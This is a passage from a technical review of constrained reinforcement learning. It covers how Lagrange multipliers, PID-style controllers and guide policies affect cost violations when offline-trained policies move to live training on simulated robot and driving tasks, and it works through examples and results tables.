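In live training, SAC-lag's policy maximises $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ plus a small entropy bonus, so with a multiplier of 0.65, one unit of predicted cost cancels 0.65 units of predicted reward. The offline value of 1500 is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not give BEAR-lag's policy loss. If it had the same units, a single step outside the zone would outweigh more than twice the return of 604 that Marvel reached for a whole episode. But BEAR-lag also limits departures from the logged behaviour, so its multiplier is weighed against that restriction as well as against reward.

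Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant $\rho$ leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the best Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ by $\rho$. An offline method that normalises rewards differently from the live one therefore ends with a different $\lambda$ for the same behaviour.

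The multiplier also depends on which policies training can reach. Let $R(C)$ be the highest return available at cost $C$. Maximising $R(C)-\lambda C$ requires $R'(C)=\lambda$, so the right multiplier is the slope of this curve at the cost limit, or the return gained by allowing one more unit of cost. Offline training keeps the policy close to the logged data, so its curve differs from the one for live training and may have a different slope at the same limit.

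If an offline critic overestimates cost, dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier for as long as training runs, so the multiplier of 1500 may partly reflect the length of offline training. Chen and colleagues don't report how the multiplier grew, so this is a conjecture.

### Starting too low and starting too high

If dual ascent starts with a multiplier of zero and uses a step size of 0.001 and a cost limit of 20, and cost stays at 100 per episode, each update adds $0.001\times(100-20)=0.08$ to the multiplier. The multiplier passes its target of 0.65 after 9 updates. At three episodes per update, that takes 27 episodes, with a total excess cost of 2,160.

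If the multiplier starts at 1500 and cost stays at zero, each update subtracts $0.001\times20=0.02$, so reaching 0.65 takes about 75,000 updates, or 225,000 episodes. Live training on BallCircle lasted 500 updates, which would lower the multiplier only to 1490. No episode would exceed the limit, but the policy would learn almost nothing about reward. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep the size of its updates consistent. With that scaling, reward has 61% of the weight at a multiplier of 0.65 and 0.07% at 1500.

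A multiplier that starts too low causes violations, which soon push it up, while one that starts too high causes stagnation that in practice does not end. Most of this difference comes from how far the multiplier has to move to reach its target, but the speed at which it moves also contributes. Cost on BallCircle can be at most 20 below the limit but as much as 180 above it, so dual ascent can raise the multiplier up to nine times as fast as it can lower it.

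This makes zero a common starting value. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark of simulated safety tasks, describes the same tradeoff: a higher initial value makes exploration safer but can prevent the agent from completing the task, while a lower one delays the search for safe policies. Zero is riskier after offline training than for an untrained policy, because the policy may already be safe and the first live updates then train it on reward alone.

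Chen and colleagues tested how the multiplier's starting value affects live training. They re-fitted the critics first, then used dual ascent with the multiplier starting either at zero or at a value found by trial (0.65 on BallCircle and 0.5 on CarRun). On BallCircle, the hand-picked value kept cost under control, while starting at zero led to significant violations and slower convergence. They show this in learning curves but don't count the episodes over the limit. When they used the offline critics without re-fitting them, the hand-picked value still did better than zero but worse than the full method.

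A good starting value therefore helps, but finding 0.65 by trial requires live runs with worse values, and those runs incur the cost that the starting value is supposed to prevent. Chen and colleagues know of no theory that reliably predicts a good starting value. A larger step size would reduce the number of updates needed in both cases in the example, but at a step size of 0.1, one update at a cost of 100 takes the multiplier from zero to 8, twelve times the target.

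### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as the output of a controller, which adjusts an input to hold a measured quantity at a set level, as a thermostat does with temperature. Dual ascent is integral control because it responds only to the accumulated error. The multiplier rises as long as cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The strong penalty then pushes cost well below the limit, the multiplier falls too far, and cost rises again.

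The mathematics resembles a mass on a spring. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $f$ the negative return and $g$ the cost minus the limit. In continuous time, gradient training and dual ascent follow

$$\dot\theta=-\nabla f-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha g.$$

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

$$\ddot\theta+A\dot\theta+\alpha g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g.$$

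The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the matrix $A$ acts as friction. With too little friction, the cost swings above and below the limit. If the multiplier also responds to the current error, its equation becomes $\dot\lambda=\alpha g+\beta\dot g$, and the friction matrix becomes $A+\beta\nabla g\nabla g^\top$. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it never reduces friction.

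The full rule has three terms, which gives it the name PID (proportional, integral, derivative):

$$\lambda_k=\max\bigl(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k\bigr).$$

- The proportional term uses the current error, $\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-\kappa$. It responds at once and disappears when cost returns to the limit.
- The integral term uses the running sum $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$. It is dual ascent, and it supplies the lasting penalty that keeps cost at the limit.
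- The derivative term uses the latest increase, $\partial_k=\max(0,J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1}))$. It opposes rising cost, even below the limit, and ignores falling cost.

With invented gains of $K_P=0.01$, $K_I=0.001$ and $K_D=0.02$ and a limit of 20, a short rise in cost gives these multipliers:

| Cost | Error | Running sum | Increase | PID multiplier | Integral term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
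| 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | −2 | 0 | 8 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| 24 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The PID multiplier is already positive at a cost of 18, which is still within the limit. It peaks when cost peaks and then drops quickly, whereas the integral term alone keeps growing after cost starts to fall.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for live training. With integral control alone, cost oscillated or returned slowly to the limit in most environments. On a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding a proportional term removed the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. In noisy runs on the same task, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to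 the limit.

They also summed, over all of training, the amount by which each policy's average cost exceeded the limit. Proportional control lowered this sum across four environments and a wide range of integral gains. This sum is a better measure of safety during learning than final cost, but it leaves out single episodes that exceed the limit when the policy's average is within it.

A high integral gain also removed the oscillations in cost but lowered returns. The multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, which left the policy little steady reward signal to learn from. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation, which is consistent with this result if the warning refers to oscillation in the multiplier and not in the cost.

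These policies all learned live from the start. A warm start changes the controller's problem, because the policy begins with established behavior and its critics may be wrong about any other behavior.

### Marvel's adaptive gains

Chen and colleagues adapted PID control to this setting. Let $c_t$ be the episode cost at update $t$ and $e_t=c_t-\kappa$ the error. A tilde marks a moving average that gives recent values more weight. The multiplier is

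$$\lambda_t=\max\bigl(0,\;K_p\tilde e_t+I_t+K_dD_t\bigr),$$

$$I_t=\max(0,\;I_{t-1}+K_ie_t),\qquad D_t=\max(0,\;\tilde c_t-\tilde c_{t-d}).$$

The derivative term compares the smoothed cost with its value $d$ updates earlier, so a single noisy episode has little effect.

The main text describes $c_t$ as a discounted total, but an appendix describes it as the undiscounted total, which is probably correct. With a discount factor of 0.99 and cost spread evenly over a BallCircle episode, a discounted limit of 20 would allow about 46 steps outside the zone, but the trained policy ended at 19.8, close to an undiscounted limit of 20.

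The new part is that the gains change during training. Let $\bar c_t$ and $\sigma_t$ be the average and standard deviation of the most recent smoothed costs. Then

$$K_p\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\Bigl[K_p\Bigl(1+\eta_p\frac{\bar c_t-\kappa}{\bar c_t}\Bigr)\Bigr],\qquad K_i\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\Bigl[K_i\Bigl(1+\eta_i\frac{\bar c_t-\kappa}{\bar c_t}\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

$$K_d\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\Bigl[K_d\Bigl(1+\eta_d\frac{\sigma_t}{\bar c_t}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

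Clipping keeps each gain between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. All three coefficients $\eta$ are 0.05, and the initial gains are $K_p=0.0001$ and $K_i=K_d=0.00001$. Chen and colleagues used the same settings in every environment.

If recent cost averages 100, the fraction is $(100-20)/100=0.8$, and $K_p$ rises by 4% to 0.000104. If it averages 10, the fraction is −1, and $K_p$ falls by 5% to 0.000095. The controller's response therefore strengthens while cost is over the limit and weakens once cost falls below it.

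However, the formula can lower the gains much faster than it raises them. When the average cost is above the limit, the fraction never reaches 1, so a gain grows by less than 5% per update. The fraction has no lower bound when the cost is below the limit. At an average cost of 1 it is −19, which would cut $K_p$ by 95% in one update, but clipping stops the fall at a tenth of the initial value. Returning from there to the initial value takes 59 updates at a cost of 100. The controller is therefore weakest after a period of low cost, and would respond weakly if the cost then jumped. At an average cost of exactly zero, the formula divides by zero, so any implementation needs a safeguard.

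The derivative gain never falls, because $\sigma_t$ cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues suggest that resetting it might help when conditions change.

The published gains are also small for a target of 0.65. With fixed gains, the multiplier takes 803 updates to reach 0.65 if the controller starts with no accumulated error and cost stays at 100. Adaptive gains shorten this to 108 updates, and dual ascent with the step size that Chen and colleagues list, 0.0001, takes 82. These counts leave out smoothing and the derivative term, which adds at most 0.01 here.

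Yet in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the controller lowered cost much faster than dual ascent, and on BallCircle the full method came close to its best result within about 20 updates. The published settings alone don't explain this speed. Cost may have fallen at a smaller multiplier, or the controller may have run several times for each batch of episodes. The algorithm also takes an initial controller state as input, but they do not list its value. If that state was not zero, the method may still have depended on a well-chosen starting multiplier.

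The multiplier would fall from 1500 even more slowly than with dual ascent, because at zero cost the integral term falls by 0.0002 per update, and by less as $K_i$ shrinks. The controller can avoid this stagnation only by discarding the offline multiplier.

### What the controller changed in the experiments

Chen and colleagues compared four combinations of critics and multiplier rules. With re-fitted critics and dual ascent, live training took much longer to bring cost down. With the adaptive controller and critics straight from offline training, the policy struggled to improve, much like a plain warm start. This second result supports the view that a faster multiplier cannot make up for misleading critics. The plain warm start is less clear evidence because the main text says that all baselines used the controller, while an appendix says that the warm start did not.

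The most informative comparison for safety is between fixed and adaptive gains, both with re-fitted critics. With fixed gains, average cost ended close to the limit, but cost fluctuated widely during training and often exceeded the limit by a large amount. Chen and colleagues explain that fixed gains keep correcting just as strongly when cost is already near the limit. Adaptive gains made cost steadier. On CarCircle and HalfCheetah, the poorer cost control under fixed gains also lowered reward.

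Average costs alone would have made the fixed controller look nearly safe. Chen and colleagues describe the constraint violations in text and plots but do not report how many there were or how large they were, so it is unclear how much the adaptive gains reduced them.

Adaptation also made poor initial gains less harmful. Performance dropped markedly when Chen and colleagues used the gains from FSRL, a public library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Letting these gains adapt raised reward and made cost more stable. Varying the three coefficients between 0.01 and 0.5 made little difference to reward and cost by the end of training, but this is a lenient test because the controller's main task comes at the beginning.

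### How much the best multiplier varies

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how well one choice of multiplier or controller serves different tasks. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, later revised as *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four with speed limits. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and recorded the return and cost over the last 5% of training. Plotting return against cost gives an estimate of the curve $R(C)$.

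The best multiplier depended strongly on the task. The slope of the curve also changed within a task, so a multiplier that suits one limit can be wrong for another. Tightening the limit slightly reduces return a lot where the curve is steep, but hardly at all where it is flat.

Spoor and colleagues then compared dual ascent with PID control at two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks, with ten seeds per setting. Neither rule was consistently better, and the ranking depended on the limit. This tempers the results of Stooke and colleagues, but the studies used different measures. Stooke and colleagues summed violations throughout learning, where damping should help most, while Spoor and colleagues compared each rule with the best tradeoff that a fixed multiplier could reach. Spoor and colleagues also trained their policies live from the start, for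 35 million steps, so their comparison provides little evidence about the first episodes after offline training.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar spread in a more recent sweep of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1000. The final return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty for multipliers up to 1 in DarkRoom, a simple grid world, up to 10 for a simulated car and HalfCheetah, and up to 30 for a point robot and a simulated ant. An offline value of 1500 would be far above the usable range in all five environments, if its units were the same.

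The multiplier's learning rate also needs tuning. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), changing this rate noticeably altered the learning curves on a simulated car with a speed limit. The effect was stronger in a method that used a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state.

To correct for differences in reward scale, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that both have equal influence at $\lambda=1$. When they scaled the rewards of one task by 0.1, 1 and 10, learning was nearly identical in all three cases with the correction but differed greatly without it. This could make offline and live multipliers easier to compare, though they did not test it after offline training. It would not correct a multiplier that an inaccurate critic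 had driven up.

### Choosing multipliers from logged data alone

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a continuously adjusted multiplier. Their method, O3SRL, chooses among a few candidates between 0 and 5 during offline training. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a candidate $\lambda$ according to the current probabilities.
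2. Replace each logged reward $r$ with $r-\lambda\bigl(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\bigr)$. Over a long discounted episode, these rewards add up to the Lagrangian.
3. Improve the policy on the modified rewards with ten updates of an ordinary offline algorithm.
4. Estimate the policy's value under the modified rewards and change the probability of $\lambda$ accordingly.

The last step uses EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices in which only the chosen option's outcome is visible. The multiplier is meant to make the Lagrangian small, so EXP3 lowers a candidate's probability when its value is high. It therefore favours large multipliers when cost is over the limit, because they give low values, and small ones when cost is under it. Earlier Lagrangian methods needed a separate estimate of the policy's cost in every round, which tends to be unreliable. EXP3 removes that need, but the value estimate still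 comes from offline training.

Chemingui and colleagues compared O3SRL with five fixed candidates on DroneCircle, where a simulated drone flies around a circle. The table gives normalised reward first, then cost as a multiple of the limit. The candidates run from 0 in the first column to 5 in the fifth.

| Limit | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 / 18.18 | 0.86 / 16.52 | 0.55 / 2.47 | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
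| 20 | 0.90 / 4.54 | 0.87 / 4.33 | 0.75 / 2.80 | 0.49 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.90 / 2.27 | 0.87 / 2.21 | 0.82 / 1.88 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

At a limit of 20, cost dropped from 56 with the third candidate to less than 1 with the fourth, and no fixed candidate had a cost just below the limit. By switching between candidates, O3SRL used more of the permitted cost and earned a higher reward than any safe fixed candidate. The advantage was small at the two stricter limits and larger at 40.

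The range of candidate multipliers still needs to suit the task. With a maximum multiplier of 2 instead of 5 and a cost limit of 5, cost rose to 7.2 times the limit on BallCircle and 13.3 times on DroneCircle. A maximum of 10 brought cost to almost zero on both but lowered reward. On BallCircle, multipliers up to 2 were therefore too weak offline, while 0.65 was enough for live training with SAC-lag. The comparison is loose because the limits and algorithms differ, but it gives little reason to expect an offline multiplier to suit live training.

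O3SRL was the only method in the comparison to keep average cost within the limit of 5 on all eight tasks. On DroneRun, however, one of its three seeds exceeded the limit. Average cost on that task was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across seeds. Since cost cannot be negative, one seed must have had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two almost none.

The method as tested also differs from the one the theory covers. The convergence result applies to the average of all policies produced during training, but O3SRL returns only the last one because storing them all would take too much memory. The last policy can violate the limit even when the average satisfies it. Chemingui and colleagues leave the move to live training for future work, and nobody has yet tested whether the multipliers that O3SRL favours offline would make good starting values.

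### Acting before cost exceeds the limit

One objection to all the live controllers is that they react too late. They use the measured cost of completed episodes, so the agent has to incur cost before the multiplier can rise. In the earlier example, while the cost is 100, each update comes after three episodes with a total excess cost of 240. Even a controller that found the right multiplier at the first update could not prevent that first 240, and the new multiplier would affect behaviour only through later policy updates.

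The derivative term partly solves this problem. In the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, it raised the multiplier while cost was still climbing towards a limit of 200, and it prevented the overshoot. This works if cost rises gradually and the limit is high enough for the rise to be detected before cost reaches it. If a single policy update takes cost from 11 to 100, the first detectable rise is already a violation. Marvel's smoothing delays the signal further. If the constraint allows no unsafe steps, any cost above zero is a violation, so the derivative term has no earlier rise to react to.

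A controller could instead use the cost critic's prediction and act before the next episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that this failed in its experiments with camera images. The critic was so biased that the agent could not learn a safe policy, and a standard correction for biased critics did not help. Setting the multiplier from the measured, undiscounted cost of each training episode was stable as long as the learning rate was low.

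If the critic halved every cost, for example, such a controller would receive an estimate of 20 for a true cost of 40 and leave the multiplier unchanged. The rank correlations for random states are low, which suggests that this risk is greater after offline training.

The objection therefore holds for sudden jumps but is weaker for gradual increases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cost can spike during the first live updates before the controller brings it down. On CarRun, after offline training with BEAR-lag, their full method's cost rose from 17 to 60, three times the limit, after 100 updates and ended at 19.2 after 500.

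## Experiments with an offline policy as guide

In the warm starts described so far, every live update changes the offline policy, so a bad update can undo the safe behaviour the policy learned from the log. An alternative is to freeze the offline policy and train a new one beside it. The frozen policy, called the guide policy, acts for part of each live episode, so the new policy does not have to control whole episodes while it is still untrained.

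### Handing over the episode in stages

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, divide each episode of $H$ steps at a step $h$:

1. The guide policy acts for the first $h$ steps and the new policy for the remaining $H-h$.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the new policy and its critic on the recorded steps.
3. Once the two policies together perform well enough, $h$ drops to the next value on a decreasing list.
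4. At $h=0$ the new policy acts alone.

Suppose a task gives a reward only if the agent picks the right one of two actions at each of 20 steps. Random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. If the guide makes the first 19 choices correctly, the new policy needs two tries on average to find the last one. It then needs two more for the choice before it, and so on back to the first step, for a total of about 40 tries.

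This works only if the guide visits the states that the best policy visits. The paper's proof assumes that the guide's probability of visiting each of these states is at most $C$ times lower than the best policy's. The guide's actions in those states need not be good.

The experiments used tasks without a cost. In one, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. With a log of 100,000 steps for a medium-sized maze, ordinary fine-tuning of the offline policy reached a score of 15.7 after a million live steps, and Jump-Start reached 81.5. With a log of a million steps, fine-tuning scored 92.4 and Jump-Start 93.1. On another task, where a robot hand opens a door, the guide lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5 with the full log.

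In these runs, the new policy started with untrained networks. When Uchendu and colleagues instead started from copies of the offline policy and critics, the score in the medium maze with the smaller log fell from 81.5 to 15.8. They found that copying tends to help when the log is large and good, and to hurt when it is poor.

Changing $h$ also changes the problem that the new policy faces. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the guide as replacing the task's starting states with easier ones, and warns that disruption to learning can make the agent unlearn its current policy. In a constrained task, each reduction of $h$ would therefore be a small transition of its own. The threshold for reducing $h$ is based on reward, so the original method does not delay the handover while cost is high.

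### Guided Online Distillation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this scheme to constrained tasks in *Guided Online Distillation*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. Their method, GOLD, is meant to provide safety and also to replace a large, slow network with a small, fast one.

The guide is a decision transformer, a network that selects actions by predicting the next item in a sequence. Its input is the last 20 time steps, each consisting of the reward still to come, the state and the action. It learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions by minimising the squared error. Neither its input nor its loss includes cost, so it avoids hazards only as far as it imitates demonstrations that avoided them.

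The new policy is an ordinary network with two layers of 256 units. In the Safety Gym tasks, the transformer has about 670,000 parameters, roughly ten times as many as the new policy. On the same graphics card, the transformer takes 0.31 seconds to make a hundred decisions and the new policy takes 0.03 seconds.

Live training follows a list of guide lengths $H_1, H_2, \ldots, H_m$. At each length, the two policies collect episodes together, and the small network trains on them for a set number of steps before the next length begins. Unlike Jump-Start, the published algorithm has no performance threshold, so the guide length changes on schedule regardless of how well the new policy performs.

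The replay buffer therefore mixes steps from two policies. An ordinary critic estimates the value of the current policy, and Li and colleagues argue that such a mixture makes it inaccurate for the small network's own trajectories. They use implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead, which learns a value $V(s)$ for each state from recorded actions alone:

$$\mathcal L_V=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl|q-\mathbb 1\{u<0\}\bigr|\,u^2\Bigr],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

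$$\mathcal L_Q=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(r'+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

With $q=0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the actions recorded in that state. A higher $q$ moves it towards the highest of these values. If two actions occur equally often and have values 0 and 10, $q=0.9$ gives $V=9$. The target never uses the value of an action outside the buffer, which avoids the main source of error in critics trained on logged data. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds $V(s)$. Since the guide produces most of the early steps, the small network probably begins by copying mainly the guide's better actions.

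### What a fixed weight on cost gives up

GOLD has no cost critic and no Lagrange multiplier. It subtracts cost from the reward at every step,

$$r'=r-w\,c,$$

with a weight $w$ that stays the same throughout training. (The paper writes a plus sign, so its coefficient has to be negative to act as a penalty.) Li and colleagues give neither the weight nor the cost limit.

This objective does not include the limit. Of the two invented BallCircle policies from the first section, the fast one scores higher when the weight is below 4.83 and the cautious one scores higher when it is above, whether the limit is 20 or 50. So the trained policy's safety depends on someone choosing a suitable weight beforehand.

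A fixed weight also can't adapt during the transition. If cost jumps to five times the limit, dual ascent or a PID controller increases the weight on cost, however slowly, while GOLD keeps training with the old weight. If $w$ were raised by hand, the single critic would have to relearn its values, because they combine reward and cost. With separate critics, a new multiplier takes effect at the next policy update.

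In return, there is no offline multiplier to carry over, and the objective stays the same while the policy learns. The critic also counts only future cost, so cost the guide has already incurred in an episode does not distort the new policy's training. An adaptive multiplier based on the whole episode's cost lacks this advantage.

### Results on simulated robots and driving scenes

Li and colleagues tested GOLD on Safety Gym and Bullet Safety Gym, with around 100,000 demonstrations per task from expert policies that earned high rewards and met the cost requirements. They also tested it on driving, with demonstrations from human drivers. The MetaDrive simulator replayed real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with about 10,000 scenes for training and 1,000 for testing. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so they presumably did not react to the car being tested.

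Two of the compared methods, IQL with cost in the reward and CVPO (constrained variational policy optimisation), learned live from the start without a guide. CVPO works with a cost limit directly. Each cell gives return, then cost.

| Task | Guide alone | IQL from scratch | CVPO from scratch | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 450.3 / 40.4 | 630.7 / 17.5 | 502.5 / 7.4 | 688.3 / 3.2 |
| Car-Gather | 7.1 / 0.38 | 10.3 / 0.23 | 10.2 / 0.18 | 14.0 / 0.14 |
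| Point-Goal | 24.1 / 15.2 | 31.6 / 10.5 | 32.1 / 8.5 | 33.9 / 8.3 |
| Point-Button | 27.8 / 17.3 | 35.1 / 8.4 | 38.2 / 7.5 | 44.8 / 6.5 |
| Point-Push | 4.6 / 45.4 | 5.3 / 34.1 | 2.5 / 19.3 | 8.0 / 20.4 |
| Car-Goal | 16.4 / 49.9 | 22.8 / 20.4 | 19.8 / 24.3 | 30.5 / 10.8 |
| Car-Button | 26.5 / 20.8 | 28.9 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 8.8 | 42.0 / 6.5 |
| Car-Push | 2.6 / 58.9 | 3.8 / 23.3 | 3.0 / 19.3 | 5.1 / 17.4 |
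| Waymo scenes | 133.5 / 1.25 | 26.3 / 2.57 | 113.5 / 1.05 | 143.7 / 1.15 |

GOLD had a higher return and a lower cost than IQL from scratch on every task, so it would have scored higher at any weight $w$. The guide therefore led to a better policy that IQL from scratch had missed, not just a different tradeoff between reward and cost. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that agents without a guide get stuck among hazards.

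The guide was worse on both measures than IQL from scratch on all eight benchmark tasks. It seems to help because of the states it leads the agent to, as the theory of Jump-Start suggests. On Car-Circle, a guide trained by plain imitation had almost the same cost as the transformer, 41.4 against 40.4, but a lower return of 366.9. The policy trained with this guide reached a return of 628.4 and a cost of 13.6, close to IQL from scratch. A guide's own cost is therefore a poor predictor of the final cost of the policy it helps to train.

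The benefit does not depend entirely on IQL. With CVPO as the live algorithm, adding the transformer guide lowered cost on seven of the eight benchmark tasks, including from 24.3 to 12.2 on Car-Goal, but raised it from 8.5 to 11.5 on Point-Goal.

In the driving scenes, GOLD mainly improved how often the car reached its destination. It succeeded in 73% of the scenes, compared with 54% for the guide alone and 58% for CVPO from scratch. On the project's website, Li and colleagues describe CVPO's driving as too jerky in a left turn and too conservative in a right turn. Costs differed little, except for IQL from scratch. GOLD's cost was 1.15, with a standard deviation of 2.05, and the guide's was 1.25. If that standard deviation is across the 1,000 test scenes, chance alone would produce a difference of about this size.

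### The guide's cost in the first live episodes

These costs are for trained policies. During the transition, the guide acts first, and in the earliest episodes it controls almost every step. Li and colleagues describe the states that the guide reaches as relatively safe, but its cost on Car-Circle was 40.4, so the earliest episodes there should each have a cost of about 40, more than twelve times that of the final policy.

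Suppose, for illustration, that the cost limit is 20, $h$ falls steadily from the full episode to zero, the guide's cost is spread evenly over its steps, and the new policy never incurs any cost. The guide alone would add an average cost of 20.2 per episode over the schedule. Cost would exceed the limit for the first half of the schedule, and the average excess cost would be about 5 per episode. A shorter schedule reduces the total excess cost but gives the new policy control sooner.

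Li and colleagues plot cost during training for Car-Circle and Car-Button but do not count the episodes that exceed a cost limit. They say that guidance saves the policy from repeated exposure to hazards. This is plausible compared with training from scratch, where early exploration can be worse, but it doesn't show that the first live episodes are safe. In those episodes, a guide that kept within the limit would help more than one with a high return. Policies that take over only when danger is predicted address a different part of the problem.

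### Policy Expansion and the guides in Marvel's comparison

Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the guide and the new policy compete at every step. Each proposes an action, $a_g$ and $a_n$, and the critic's values set the probability of following the guide:

$$P(\text{guide})=\frac{e^{Q(s,a_g)/\alpha}}{e^{Q(s,a_g)/\alpha}+e^{Q(s,a_n)/\alpha}}.$$

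The guide remains part of the final policy and can keep acting in states where its actions have the higher value. With $1/\alpha=3$, the setting used for the locomotion tasks, the guide acts 95% of the time if the critic rates its action one unit higher. If the critic wrongly rates it one unit lower, the guide acts only 5% of the time. The method therefore relies on the critic from the first live step, whereas Jump-Start lets the guide act without consulting the critic.

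On tasks without a cost, Policy Expansion had a higher overall return than the other methods in the paper, including a version of Jump-Start in which $h$ falls linearly. Policy Expansion carries both the offline critic and the log over to live training. Removing the critic greatly lowered performance, and removing the log lowered it less. Performance also dropped when the offline policy kept training instead of staying frozen.

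Chen and colleagues adapted Jump-Start and Policy Expansion to constrained tasks by adding Marvel's adaptive multiplier controller, but the results were poor. The table gives return and cost; the cost limit is always 20. "Early" means after 100 updates and "final" after 500, except on AntCircle and HalfCheetah, where they mean after 800 and 4,000. In the last two rows, the guide comes from BEAR-lag instead of CPQ.

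| Task | Guide alone | Jump-Start, early | Jump-Start, final | Policy Expansion, early | Policy Expansion, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | −7.6 / 137.5 | 1.6 / 165.4 | 0.0 / 119.7 | −4.3 / 39.9 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | −120.5 / 37.2 | 174.0 / 92.1 | 270.3 / 42.9 | −555.6 / 88.8 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 2.4 / 36.3 | 1.1 / 130.0 | −0.5 / 69.4 | −12.6 / 142.9 |
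| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | −186.4 / 140.8 | 126.6 / 128.2 | −183.6 / 112.5 | 153.0 / 38.8 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 1.9 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 27.6 / 3.8 | −70.6 / 0.0 | −155.6 / 0.2 |
| BallCircle (BEAR-lag) | 394.0 / 19.0 | 4.7 / 150.2 | 10.5 / 163.0 | 24.5 / 129.4 | −13.6 / 5.8 |
| CarRun (BEAR-lag) | 270.0 / 17.0 | 125.0 / 84.2 | 31.9 / 113.6 | 97.8 / 15.2 | 200.6 / 34.0 |

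With Jump-Start on BallCircle, the ball ended up spending about 165 of 200 steps outside the safe zone and earned almost no reward, so it was probably not circling. The same live algorithm without offline training ended with a return of 241.7 and a cost of 10.9. A guide-based method did well only on AntCircle, where Policy Expansion's final return of 6.9 was the highest in the comparison.

The early cost of Jump-Start on BallCircle is also hard to explain if the handover was slow. The guide's average cost over a whole episode was 11, so it can't add more than that when it controls only part of one, and the new policy adds at most one unit per step. For the total to reach 137.5, the new policy must therefore act for at least 127 of the 200 steps. Either the new policy already controlled most of each episode after a fifth of the training, or the figure comes from tests of the new policy alone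 and doesn't measure the cost of the live episodes. Chen and colleagues do not give the handover schedule.

### What could explain the difference

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures of both methods to the uncorrected critics. On BallCircle, the reward critic from CPQ tended to rank logged states in reverse, so Policy Expansion may often have favoured the worse of two proposed actions. If Jump-Start's new policy learned from the same critic, its updates would have had the same problem. GOLD avoids inherited errors because it learns its critic during live training. The untrained networks that did best with a small log in the original Jump-Start experiments also avoid them. The uncorrected critics are probably the strongest single explanation for the failures, but nobody has tested this by running Jump-Start with re-fitted critics.

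The live algorithms differ as well. IQL imitates the better actions in the buffer, including the guide's. SAC-lag moves the policy towards whatever action the critics rate highest, even if that action isn't in the buffer, so the guide's data help only by training the critics. GOLD's results with CVPO show that a guide can help without IQL, but they don't show that it would help SAC-lag.

Marvel's controller may have made the handover worse. If the guide acts for 180 steps of a BallCircle episode and its cost is spread evenly, it uses 9.9 of the 20 units of cost allowed. The new policy can then spend 10 of its 20 steps outside the zone without exceeding the limit, although at that rate it would have a cost of 100 over a whole episode. A total cost near 11 also keeps the multiplier low and shrinks the controller's proportional and integral gains to their minimum within about 56 updates, so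 the controller would respond weakly just as the new policy took over. On CarRun, a guide with a cost of 72 could have the opposite effect, raising the multiplier because of violations that the new policy cannot prevent. Both cases assume that the controller used the cost of the whole episode, as it does in Marvel.

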